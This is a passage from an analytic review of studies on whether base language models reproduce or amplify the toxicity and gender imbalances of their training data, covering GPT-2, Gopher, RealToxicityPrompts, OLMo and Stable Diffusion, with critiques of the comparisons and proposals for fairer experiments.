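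The conversion assumes that every sample has the same chance of being toxic. That is reasonable without a prompt, since all the samples begin from the same token, but it fails for an average over many prompts. If half the prompts never lead to toxic text and the other half do so 10% of the time, the average rate is 5%. But the toxicity probability over 25 samples averages 0.46, which converts to only 2.5%.

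GPT-2's 1.6% is well below the 4.3% for WebText. On the log-odds scale the difference is about −1.0, which looks like a considerable aversion to toxicity. But the two percentages describe different things:

- The samples have at most 20 tokens, and the corpus figure is for whole documents. The effect of length could go either way. If a document of 500 tokens were 25 independent stretches like GPT-2's samples, and one toxic stretch made the whole document toxic, then 33% of documents would be toxic. In practice a single insult has little effect on the score of a long article.
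- An unprompted sample imitates the start of a document, which is often a headline or the first line of a news story. Toxicity may be less common there than further down the page.
- Top-p truncation tends to make rare harms rarer.
- The classifier is less accurate on GPT-2's text.

With this many differences, the gap between 1.6% and 4.3% is no evidence of a preference in either direction.

Comparisons between the models are more useful, since all of them had the same length, sampler and classifier. The comparisons use expected maximum toxicity, the average of the highest score among a given number of samples. GPT-1, trained on books with a high rate of toxic sentences, reached high scores in fewer samples than the other models. CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text to write, produced much lower maximum scores with its Wikipedia code. GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI designed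 to resemble GPT-2's, scored close to GPT-2. So across models, the toxicity of unprompted text followed the toxicity of the training data, at least in rank order.

The result for GPT-2 doesn't depend much on the classifier. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity over 100 unprompted samples was 0.65 according to Perspective and 0.64 when Müller and Laurent repeated the measurement with Detoxify.

### The Gopher comparison

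Rae and colleagues compared much more closely matched samples of model output and training data. They used six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens of MassiveText. They drew 25,000 unprompted samples of up to 100 tokens from each model and cut off any unfinished sentence at the end. To measure toxicity in the training data, they took random passages of up to 100 tokens from MassiveText and trimmed them in the same way. They weighted these passages by how often each part of the corpus appeared in training, so the result describes the mix of text the models were trained on.

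| Text | Mean score | Median score | 95th percentile | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.296 | 0.8% |
| 44 million parameters | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.240 | 0.6% |
| 117 million | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.6% |
| 417 million | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.6% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.240 | 0.5% |
| 7.1 billion | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.192 | 0.4% |
| 280 billion | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.223 | 0.4% |

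Every model's unprompted text was slightly less toxic than its training data on every measure. Rae and colleagues conclude that, without a prompt, the models don't amplify the toxicity of the corpus. This is the best evidence on unprompted text, and it counts against the idea that base models have a general bias toward abusive text.

The shortfall in toxic text is much weaker evidence that the models have an aversion to it. In log-odds, the shortfall is about 0.3 for the smallest model and 0.7 for the largest. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 0.4% of 25,000 samples is about 100 toxic texts, with a standard error of about 10. But the samples came from top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens. There is no way to tell how much of the shortfall the sampler explains without a second set of samples drawn without this truncation.

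The comparison also covers only one context, so a slope of 1.14 with no tilt and a slope of 1 with a tilt of −0.7 would explain the fall from 0.8% to 0.4% equally well.

A smaller mismatch is in where the texts begin. Gopher's training program put the start token before each excerpt from a document. For documents shorter than about 7,700 bytes, which include most web pages, the excerpt always began at the first word. Unprompted samples therefore mostly imitate the openings of pages, while the passages used for the data rate came from anywhere in a document. Code could also distort the comparison. The GitHub part of MassiveText had some of the highest toxicity scores, probably because the classifier is unreliable on text so unlike a news comment. If the models wrote less code than their data contained, or code that the classifier scored differently, the means would differ for reasons unrelated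 to abuse.

The effect of size is also hard to interpret. The share of toxic samples fell from 0.6% in the three smallest models to 0.4% in the two largest, further from the data rate of 0.8%, whereas an ordinary learning error should shrink in better models. A growing tendency to avoid toxic text would produce this pattern, but so would truncation that removes more toxic text from the larger models' output. The trend also isn't smooth, because the mean toxicity score is lowest at 7.1 billion parameters and rises slightly at 280 billion.

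Rae and colleagues also report toxicity probabilities over 25 samples, so the conversion used for GPT-2 can be checked against their direct counts. The 280-billion-parameter model had a toxicity probability of 0.15, which converts to 0.65% per sample, compared with 0.4% in the direct count. For all six models, the converted rate is 1.4 to 1.7 times the direct one. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so the two calculations must differ in some detail. GPT-2's 1.6% is therefore a rough figure, and a direct count might have been nearer 1%.

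The same table of toxicity probabilities includes two models trained on other data. One has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a web corpus that excludes every page containing a word from a list of bad words. Its toxicity probability was 0.12 (0.5% per sample), compared with 0.19 (0.8%) for the model of the same size trained on MassiveText. The other model is the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, which had a toxicity probability of 0.42 (2.2%). These differences between corpora are larger than any difference between sizes of Gopher, and Rae and colleagues infer that the choice of data probably matters more than scale.

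The last two models allow a crude estimate of the slope. The odds that a document is toxic are about 7.4 times as high in WebText as in MassiveText. The odds that a sample is toxic are only 2.6 times as high for the largest GPT-2 as for the 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model, which gives a slope of about 0.5. But this estimate rests on two points, and different teams scored the two corpora a year apart with a service that changes. If 4.3% is too high for WebText, the true slope is steeper. The estimate shows that more toxic data go with more toxic samples, but it is too rough to show that the slope is below 1.

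### The claim of amplification

Xu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that language models amplify the toxicity of their data. They had GPT-2 Large and CTRL continue 5,000 prompts for up to 200 tokens each. The prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection from a Reddit forum where people write stories based on others' ideas. With top-k sampling, GPT-2 Large had a mean toxicity of 0.216 at k = 10, 0.206 at k = 20 and 0.209 at k = 40. The mean for 5,000 WebText samples of up to 200 tokens was 0.133.

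They repeated the test under many sampling settings. Lower temperatures reduced toxicity, and larger values of k generally raised it, although the three figures above show no clear trend. Changing the top-p threshold made little difference up to 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, but toxicity increased above those values. Under all these settings, the models' output was more toxic than the WebText average.

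They ran a second test with 5,000 of the most toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. This time the trends reversed, and settings that favoured likely tokens increased toxicity, because the prompts had made toxic words likely. GPT-2 Large's mean toxicity was 0.492 at k = 10 and 0.470 at k = 40. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, made the text even more toxic.

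To explain the amplification on story prompts, Xu and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability that GPT-2 gives it. The two had a correlation of 0.96, but GPT-2's probabilities were more evenly spread. They argue that GPT-2 is therefore too likely to produce rare tokens, including toxic ones. Other researchers have proposed much the same smoothing error, and it fits the rise in toxicity once the top-p threshold passes 0.9.

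However, it can't account for most of the gap. At k = 10, the model never samples unlikely tokens. If they were responsible for the amplification, the mean should have dropped to about 0.133, but it was 0.216. The published plot of token frequencies also covers only the 200 most frequent tokens, and a flatter curve over words like "the" and "of" is weak evidence about slurs.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts all ask for fiction, such as "You are a god that hunts other gods". Stories contain villains, fights and angry dialogue, and a classifier trained on news comments will score a fictional character's insult much like a real one. The corpus counts give this explanation some support. Books and code scored highest for toxicity in MassiveText, and 9.1% of the sentences in BookCorpus were toxic. WebText, by contrast, probably contains a lot of news, since most of the most common sites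 in its public imitation are news sites.

If the fiction in WebText has a mean toxicity of 0.21, a neutral predictor will write stories with the same mean, and will appear to amplify toxicity when compared with 0.133. A fair test would compare GPT-2's stories with those that people wrote for the same prompts. Xu and colleagues didn't score the human stories, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-2 writes more toxic fiction than people do.

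The scores are means, which adds to the uncertainty. An increase from 0.133 to 0.21 could come from a few very abusive stories or from slightly higher scores on thousands of harmless ones.

The missing baseline also affects how to judge the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose. They trained a small copy of GPT-2 on toxic output, then made GPT-2 Large favour words that the toxic copy gave a low probability. This reduced mean toxicity on story prompts to between 0.134 and 0.140, about the level of WebText. They present this as a success, and it is one for someone who wants less toxic text. But if people's stories average well above 0.133, the adjusted model is less toxic than the comparable text in its data.

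The results for Gopher and GPT-2 Large are compatible because they used different comparisons. Unprompted samples from the Gopher models were a little less toxic than a matched sample of their training text, while GPT-2 Large's stories were more toxic than a corpus that consisted mostly of text other than stories.

### Newer models

No well-known study has replicated the Gopher comparison on a base model from 2025 or 2026, and the nearest recent studies had other aims. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used Detoxify to measure toxicity in 4,096 unprompted samples per model, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, in order to compare training methods. Starting the text with English Wikipedia's web address lowered toxicity both in a model trained with web addresses in its data and in an ordinary model. So even the ordinary model had learned that some sources are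 less toxic than others, as a neutral predictor should.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) tests more recent base models such as Llama 3.1, but with prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 and finds that 4.2% of its outputs score above 0.5, far more than the 1.6% that Gehman and colleagues' unprompted results imply. Because the rate for a single model varies this much with the set-up, the near match between the 4.2% and the 4.3% for WebText is weak evidence that GPT-2's outputs track its training data.

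Repeating the comparison on a current model with an open corpus, such as Olmo 3, would now be fairly easy. A researcher could draw 25,000 samples of 100 tokens at a temperature of 1, without truncating the sampling distribution, and compare them with the first 100 tokens of training documents, weighted as they were in training. The researcher could score both sets with the same version of a downloadable classifier and have people check some of each. At a toxicity rate of 0.8% in the training data, the standard error of the model's log-odds would be about 0.07, small enough to detect a shift of 0.2. Some of Olmo 3's unprompted samples may read like an assistant's replies, and the researcher would need to compare those separately from ordinary web text.

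## Toxicity after a prompt

A model whose unprompted text matches the average toxicity of its training data can still be more or less toxic than that data in particular contexts. To check for this, researchers give the model the start of a text, called a prompt, and score the toxicity of what it writes next. Many of the best-known results come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 half-sentences from Gehman and colleagues' study of the same name.

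### The prompt collection

Gehman and colleagues split OpenWebText into sentences, dropped those shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest with Perspective. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, so sentences scoring between 0.75 and 1 are as common as those scoring below 0.25. Toxic text is rare online, so a random sample would have contained very little of it.

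Finally, they cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the second is the continuation that a person wrote. Each half averages about 12 tokens and has its own toxicity score. After some cleaning, the set has 77,272 non-toxic prompts and 21,744 toxic ones, again with 0.5 as the dividing line.

### Results for five models

Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using the same sampler as in their unprompted test. They reported the toxicity probability over 25 samples, averaged over prompts. The table also gives the lowest average rate per sample compatible with each figure.

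| Model | Non-toxic prompts: toxicity probability | Lowest rate per sample | Toxic prompts: toxicity probability | Lowest rate per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.60 | 3.6% | 0.90 | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.88 | 8.1% |
| GPT-3 | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.87 | 7.8% |
| CTRL, web links code | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 7.3% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.44 | 2.3% | 0.82 | 6.6% |

GPT-2's figure of 0.48 for non-toxic prompts means that about half of those prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per sample would be enough to produce that figure. People often quote the figures for non-toxic prompts as evidence that language models produce toxic text without provocation, but a high figure can come from a low rate per sample.

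The 2.6% is a lower bound, because the conversion understates the average rate when prompts differ. If three-quarters of the prompts led to toxic text 1.5% of the time and the rest 14% of the time, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but the average rate would be 4.6%. In the most extreme case, 48% of prompts would always lead to toxic text and the others never would, for an average rate of 48%. (For Gopher's unprompted samples, the conversion gave higher rates than a direct count, so even the lower bounds are approximate.)

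A direct count is better. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* generated one continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2 with the same settings and found that 4.2% were toxic. The paper describes the prompts as non-toxic, but it selected them by their position in the dataset, so some were probably toxic. If 22% were toxic, as in the full set, GPT-2's two lower bounds would combine to 3.8%, just under the observed rate. So the true averages may not be far above the lower bounds, at least for GPT-2.

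Some prompts are much riskier than others. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 that led each of the five models to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic. The innocuous ones tended to end with an opening quotation mark or with words like "full of", which often come before a swearword. Because people write toxic text after such openings, a neutral predictor should do so too.

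### Why the human baseline isn't a data rate

The dataset includes what people wrote after each prompt, which seems to supply the missing comparison. These human continuations have a mean toxicity of 0.38, higher than the prompts' 0.29. If that were the rate of toxic continuations in the training data, models that write toxic text a few per cent of the time would seem much less toxic than their data.

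But the human baseline reflects how Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences. They needed a range of toxicity to test models, so they chose sentences by the toxicity of the whole, including the ending. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences with mild openings, and 30 of them (3%) end toxically. A sample balanced by toxicity might keep all 30 toxic sentences and 30 of the mild ones, and half of its human continuations would then be toxic. A model that writes toxic endings 5% of the time is above the 3% rate in its data, a shift of about +0.5 in log-odds, but it looks very mild compared with the sample's 50%.

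The balancing keeps every toxic ending but only 1 in 32 of the mild ones, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by 32.

This example assumes that all 1,000 openings are equally risky. If they aren't, balancing also changes the mix of openings in the test. Suppose 900 of them end toxically 1% of the time and the other 100, such as those that end with "full of", do so 21% of the time. That still makes 30 toxic endings. The risky openings are 10% of the corpus but 39% of the balanced sample, because they supply most of the toxic endings. A perfect predictor would write toxic endings 8.8% of the time on the balanced sample, even though the data rate is 3% and the human baseline is 50%. A model that scored 5% would then be less toxic than its data, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

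The effect in the real dataset must be considerable. Half of the full sentences that Gehman and colleagues drew scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Even if every toxic prompt came from one of these sentences, more than 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, or at least 35%, must have come from them too. In OpenWebText, only 2.1% of documents are toxic. The models' toxicity rates after non-toxic prompts are therefore probably higher than they would be after ordinary mild openings from the web.

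In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave 10,000 of the prompts to GLaM, a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. They plotted the toxicity of the model's continuations and the human continuations against the toxicity of the prompts. The human line starts relatively high, which the researchers attribute to the way the sentences were sampled. As the prompts become more toxic, the human line dips slightly while the model's line rises.

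### A dip that selection can produce

The dip seems to show that models, unlike people, carry on in the tone of an opening. Du and colleagues explain that toxicity is often confined to one part of a sentence and tends to come late in this dataset. Gehman and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.08 between the toxicity of the two halves of a sentence.

Selection can produce such a dip even if people closely follow the tone of an opening. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences, and a sentence counts as toxic if either half is toxic. Toxic endings follow 2% of the 9,800 mild openings and 30% of the 200 toxic openings. The corpus then has 396 toxic sentences, and a balanced sample combines them with 396 of the mild ones.

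| Opening | Toxic endings in the corpus | Toxic endings in the balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 196 of 9,800 (2%) | 196 of 592 (33%) |
| Toxic | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

In the corpus, a toxic ending is 15 times as likely after a toxic opening as after a mild one, but in the balanced sample it is slightly less likely. This is because the balancing removes most sentences with both a mild opening and a mild ending, but it can't remove sentences with toxic openings, since those are toxic whatever comes next.

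A neutral predictor trained on this corpus would write more toxic text after more toxic prompts, and on a chart like GLaM's, its line would rise while the human line fell. Du and colleagues link the rise in GLaM's line to the common observation that prompts influence language models too strongly, as when models repeat phrases. That may be true of GLaM, but comparing it with the human line in this dataset can't establish that.

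### Copying the prompt

A continuation can resemble its prompt because the model correctly predicts, in line with its training data, that an angry text will stay angry, or because the model departs from that data by repeating words more than people do.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 repeats words from its prompts. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between the number of swearwords in the prompts and in GPT-2's continuations. The copying isn't specific to abuse, since they also found correlations of 0.13 for the minority words "woman", "gay" and "black", and 0.08 for "man", "straight" and "white". They cite earlier work showing that models are biased towards copying their input, but they don't give the same correlations for the human continuations, and a person who swears in the first half of a sentence may well swear in the second.

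A model trained on cleaner text than GPT-2 was much less toxic without a prompt, but almost as toxic with one. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a corpus that excludes pages with words from a list of bad words. They put the share of toxic documents at 0.6% in C4 and 4.3% in WebText. Without a prompt, their model's toxicity probability over 25 samples was 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2. The probabilities were 0.44 for the C4 model and 0.48 for GPT-2 after non-toxic prompts, and 0.87 and 0.88 after toxic ones.

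A neutral predictor could behave like this. If hostile passages are rarer in C4 than in WebText but continue in much the same way, the two models should differ without a prompt and behave similarly with one. However, C4's word filter should have removed much of the text that shows how a passage full of swearwords continues. The C4 model may therefore have learned from other text that writers reuse their words, and applied this to swearwords it had rarely seen. This reasonable generalisation would make the model's text toxic even if the model had no inclination towards toxicity.

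CTRL's results have a similar pattern. With its Wikipedia code, CTRL was much less toxic than the other models without a prompt, but close to them with one. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising for a model trained only on Wikipedia. But CTRL was also trained on books and OpenWebText, and the code only steers the model toward the style of Wikipedia. Half a sentence from a web page apparently gives the model stronger evidence than the code does about what kind of text it is continuing.

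### Larger models

Rae and colleagues gave a tenth of the prompts to each of their six Gopher models and generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 100 tokens long. The toxicity of the continuations rose with that of the prompts, and it rose more steeply in larger models, up to about 7.1 billion parameters. One prompt calls an American politician a racist and a sexist. The 44-million-parameter model produced a confused news story, which scored 0.10 for toxicity. The 1.4-billion-parameter model added "and a misogynist, and a homophobe" and continued similarly, and its continuation scored 0.59.

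Small models' output drifts from the prompt toward average text, which is mild. As models improve, the toxicity of their output should follow the prompt more closely until it matches the data, then level off. It could also level off beyond the data if the larger models copy too much. Determining where the plateau lies requires a human baseline from a sample that wasn't balanced by toxicity.

The trend is less clear in the toxicity probabilities. After toxic prompts, they rise from 0.85 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, then fall to 0.87 and 0.89 for the two largest. After non-toxic prompts, they vary between 0.36 and 0.44 with no consistent relation to model size. The measure records only whether any of 25 samples was toxic, so it could easily miss a change in the average when most prompts already produce a toxic sample.

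Rae and colleagues also found that the continuations were almost always less toxic than their prompts. This isn't evidence of restraint, because the toxic prompts come from a sample chosen to include extreme sentences. A continuation's toxicity is only loosely related to its prompt's, so an extremely toxic prompt will usually have a less toxic continuation.

Other developers have repeated the test with their own models. *OPT* (2022) compares Meta's 175-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. All three produced more toxic continuations after more toxic prompts, and OPT had the highest rates. The paper suggests that unmoderated social media text in OPT's training data made the model more familiar with toxic language, and so more likely to both produce and detect it. A neutral predictor would behave this way, but confirming the explanation would require toxicity counts for all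 three training corpora. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports the same rise for a 130-billion-parameter Chinese and English model, whose continuations were less toxic than GPT-3's at every level of prompt toxicity.

These comparisons rank models that differ in data, size and training, and none checks a model's output against its own training corpus. They do show that every model tested was more toxic after toxic prompts, whatever its average toxicity.

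### Newer base models

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* tested four base models from 2022 to 2024 and post-trained versions of two of them. The prompts came from DecodingTrust, a benchmark with one set meant to elicit toxic text and another that isn't.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
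| Gemma 7B, base | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B, base | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 79.3% | 4.7% |

These percentages can't be average toxicity scores, although the paper describes them that way and calls them toxicity probabilities. Mistral's figure after toxic prompts would mean an average score of 0.995, which is higher than its expected maximum score of 0.86. Each figure for non-toxic prompts matches a whole number out of 1,200, to within rounding (20.33% is 244 out of 1,200). The percentages are probably the share of 1,200 prompts that led to toxic text.

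How toxic these figures make the models depends on the number of continuations per prompt. Llama's rate after non-toxic prompts would be 20% per sample if each prompt had one continuation, but could be as low as 0.9% if each had 25. The table is therefore useful for comparing the models with each other, but not with GPT-2.

Three of the base models are very similar in toxicity, although they come from different companies. Either their training data are alike in this respect or the prompts determine most of the result. The post-trained versions are much less toxic on both sets of prompts.

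The researchers also read some of the most toxic continuations. The type of toxicity, such as insults or sexual content, usually carried over from the prompt, while its severity varied with no obvious pattern. Because they chose continuations with high toxicity scores, their findings describe the kinds of toxicity models produce after such prompts, but not how often models produce it.

### Whether copying favours harm

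If a model copies the tone of its prompt, it should copy kindness as well as cruelty. The effect on toxicity scores will still look one-sided, because most text is already mild. Suppose a model copies the prompt's tone 30% of the time and otherwise writes toxic text 1% of the time. Its toxicity rate would rise from 1% to 30.7% after toxic prompts, but fall only to 0.7% after mild ones.

The model's overall toxicity rate depends on the mixture of prompts. If 1% of the prompts are toxic, the same share as in this example's corpus, the overall rate is still 1%, because the small reduction after many mild prompts balances the large increase after a few toxic ones. But 22% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic, and on that mixture the same model's rate is 7.3%. A model that copies the patterns in its corpus without favouring harmful text can therefore appear to favour it when the test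 has a much larger share of toxic prompts than the corpus.

Excessive copying and a lean towards harm should have opposite effects after mild prompts. A model that copies its prompt too much should be less toxic than its training data after these prompts, because copying makes the calibration line steeper. A lean towards harm shifts the whole line, so a model with that lean should be more toxic than its data even when the prompt is mild.

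The most relevant experiment on benign copying comes from Rae and colleagues. They turned the prompts into questions from a user and preceded them with a description of a polite assistant that included the instruction "to be respectful, polite, and inclusive". The Gopher models had no extra training for this. Toxicity no longer rose with model size, and from 117 million parameters upwards it fell slightly, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at taking the description into account. They note that Askell and colleagues found the same with other models and another toxicity classifier.

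So larger models followed a hostile half-sentence more closely when the prompt contained nothing else, but didn't become more hostile when it also included a polite description. If size strengthened a general tendency towards harm, toxicity should have risen in both conditions. The comparison is imperfect because a long description of an assistant is a much stronger cue than half a sentence, and questions differ from plain text. A cleaner test would use warm, neutral and hostile openings of equal length, and score the continuations for warmth as well as toxicity. A toxicity classifier gives nearly the same low score to a kind letter and a bus timetable, so it can't measure whether a model maintains a kind tone.

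### A fair comparison

The main prompted studies have similar limitations. All five in the table used RealToxicityPrompts, and all of them truncated the sampling distribution.

| Study | Prompts | Truncation | Text scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | About 100,000 | Top-p, 0.9 | Up to 20 tokens |
| Rae and colleagues | About 10,000 | Top-p, 0.9 | Up to 100 tokens, without unfinished sentences |
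| Du and colleagues | 10,000 | Top-k, 40 | Up to 100 tokens |
| *OPT* | 10,000 | Top-p, 0.9 | 20 tokens |
| *GLM-130B* | 10,000 | Top-p, 0.9 | First complete sentence |

A fair comparison of a base model with its data would differ in four ways.

Ideally, researchers would draw the openings at random from documents that resemble the model's effective training distribution but were kept out of training. RealToxicityPrompts, which takes its openings from OpenWebText, doesn't always meet these conditions. CTRL trained on OpenWebText, and GPT-2's corpus shares at least 2.3 million documents with it, so these models may have memorised some of the human endings. For models trained on other mixtures, the human endings come from a different corpus, so their toxicity rate may differ from the rate in the training data even without balancing.

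A random sample would contain few toxic openings, but researchers can add more without distorting the data rates if they select sentences by the toxicity of the opening and ignore the ending. In the example of 10,000 sentences, taking all 200 toxic openings and 200 random mild ones would leave the data rates at 30% and about 2%.

A test of whether continuations track training-data frequencies would use samples drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Truncation tends to lower toxicity after mild prompts and can raise it after hostile ones, so the sampling method may be part of why continuations match the toxicity of their prompts in published results.

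The human and generated continuations would be the same length and cut off in the same way. *GLM-130B* scores only the first complete sentence because Perspective's scores seemed to increase with sentence length. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often give too little context to judge whether a text is toxic, and that the classifier agreed better with human raters on longer texts. They also noticed that a hard cut can split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier scores as toxic. In RealToxicityPrompts, this can happen only to the models' continuations, because the human ones end where the sentence does.

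Finally, the same version of one classifier would score every continuation without its prompt, and people who don't know which texts humans wrote would check a sample. Perspective was trained on online comments, so neither web pages nor model output are the kind of text it was built for, as Welbl and colleagues point out.

Since each opening has only one human ending, researchers would have to group openings, for example by toxicity or subject, and compare how often the human and model endings are toxic in each group. They could also group openings by how often the model's endings are toxic. If a neutral predictor writes toxic text 10% of the time after certain openings, people's endings should be toxic after about 10% of those openings. With only 25 samples per opening, some openings would land in the 10% group by chance, so researchers should use a second batch of samples to measure each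 group's rate.

This experiment would be small by current standards. If 1% of human endings are toxic after mild openings, 20,000 openings will provide about 200 toxic endings, enough to detect a shift of 0.2 in log-odds. Far fewer toxic openings would be enough, because toxic endings are more common after them. Gehman and colleagues have released toxicity scores for all of OpenWebText, including scores for parts of documents. A researcher could train a small model on most of that corpus and take the openings and human endings from the rest.

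## Occupations, violence and moral conduct in continuations

Toxicity scores measure a text's wording and reveal little about who appears in it or what those people do, so a polite story that ends in betrayal can score lower than a foul-mouthed one that ends in a rescue. Some researchers have studied this kind of content directly, but usually only in the model's continuations. The clearest case with counts for both the training data and the continuations concerns men and women at work. These counts show how closely a base model follows its corpus and how easily a comparison can exaggerate the difference between the two, but they can't reveal a preference for harm, because gender isn't a harm.

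### Women and men at work

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the base model OLMo 7B, a forerunner of Olmo 3, with Dolma, the open corpus it was trained on. They chose 220 occupations, retrieved up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each, and searched these for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she" or "husband".

The researchers wrote 23 openings for the model. Thirteen were neutral, such as "The plumber went to", five praised the worker, and five were critical, such as "The negligent plumber fails at". OLMo continued each opening 50 times for every occupation under each of four sampling settings: plain sampling at a temperature of 1, top-k at 40, top-p at 0.9, and a temperature of 0.7. That makes about a million continuations from the base model. The paper's total of over 16 million for three models is more than this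 design would produce. The researchers discarded continuations with both male and female words, or with neither, and calculated the share of the rest that were about women.

In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appear more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker has the highest female share, at 84.8%. Thaler and colleagues report that the female shares of occupations in Dolma correlate strongly with those in OLMo's continuations, for every type of prompt and every sampling setting. But the female share in the continuations averages 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma.

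They call this bias amplification, meaning that the continuations contain an even smaller share of women than the data. That isn't quite the same as a more extreme rate, because in an occupation where most of the people in Dolma are women, a drop in the share of women brings it closer to 50%.

An average shift of 8.5 points could come from a tilt against women or from a slope above 1, because most occupations in Dolma are mostly male and a steep slope would lower the share of women in those occupations. The published figures can separate the two explanations, at least roughly. Thaler and colleagues give each of 22 sectors a stereotype score, which is the distance of the sector's gender split from an even one. Adding the score to 50% for mostly female sectors, or subtracting it for mostly male ones, gives the share of women. The table shows eight of the sectors with their average shifts, which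 the paper reports separately.

| Sector | Women in Dolma | Women in OLMo's continuations | Reported shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 7% | −7.3 |
| Transportation | 20% | 10% | −11.2 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | −14.1 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 29% | 15% | −15.7 |
| Administrative support | 40% | 38% | −3.0 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 30% | −12.6 |
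| Cleaning | 52% | 54% | +2.7 |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% | −5.6 |

A straight line fitted through all 22 sectors on the log-odds scale has a slope of about 1.3 and a tilt of about −0.15. The tilt has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be zero. The correlation is about 0.96, but it would be lower for single occupations because averaging over a sector removes some of the noise. The slope seems to account for most of the "amplification". OLMo exaggerates the imbalances in its training data and has at most a small lean towards men where the data are balanced.

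Sampling explains part of the steep slope. At a temperature of 0.7, a choice between "he" and "she" has a slope of 1.43, and averaging this with three other settings that barely affect such common words gives about 1.1. Thaler and colleagues found that the sampling setting and the type of prompt together account for only 2.2% of the variation in the share of women. Sampling could still have a modest effect on the slope, because the occupations differ so much that they account for nearly all the variation.

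A larger part may come from how the words are counted. In a sentence from Dolma, the gendered word needn't refer to the worker. Suppose 100 sentences mention a mechanic and a gendered word. In 60 of them the word refers to the mechanic, and six of those mechanics are women. In the other 40 it refers to a customer or relative, and 20 of those people are women. The measured data rate is 26%, although only 10% of the mechanics are women. A neutral predictor that continues "The mechanic works" with a sentence about the mechanic will write about a woman 10% of the time, so it will seem to have cut the share of women by more than half. Counting customers and relatives pulls every occupation's data rate towards the same middle value, which makes the model's line look too steep. Counting other people might also explain the large drop for doctors and nurses, since many of the people in sentences about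 doctors are patients.

Post-training reversed the direction of the shift. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo wrote about women 10.5 points more often than Dolma does, and the final assistant did so 27.1 points more often. The tuned models received questions instead of half-sentences, which may have contributed to the change.

### Apparent amplification in image models

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined how much of an apparent amplification of gender bias is due to a mismatch between prompts and training data. They studied Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and LAION, the public collection of captioned images it was trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared the share of women in these images with the share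 in training images whose captions name the occupation. They measured amplification as how many percentage points further the generated images were from an even gender split than the training images were.

The model at first seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.6 points, but more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics have captions that state the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Images whose captions don't mention gender therefore have a larger gender imbalance, and those are the captions that resemble the prompts.

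The captions also differed from the prompts in meaning. Many captions with the word "president" are about the president of a company or a basketball club, while the prompt produced heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues made the two sets of text more alike in several steps:

| Training images in the comparison | Prompts | Amplification in points |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
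| Captions without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
| All captions that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification because it includes captions that specify a woman. For those, the model only has to follow the instruction, which it did 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points, still only a sixth of the original estimate.

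These numbers don't carry over to OLMo, because an image generator isn't a next-token predictor, but the mismatch probably does. "Female engineer" is a more common phrase than "male engineer", so sentences that mark gender should contain more women than the text that usually follows "The engineer works". A comparable experiment for text would take sentences from Dolma that mention an occupation, cut them just before the first gendered word, and have OLMo continue them. If most of the 8.5 points disappeared, OLMo would be close to a neutral predictor on this subject.

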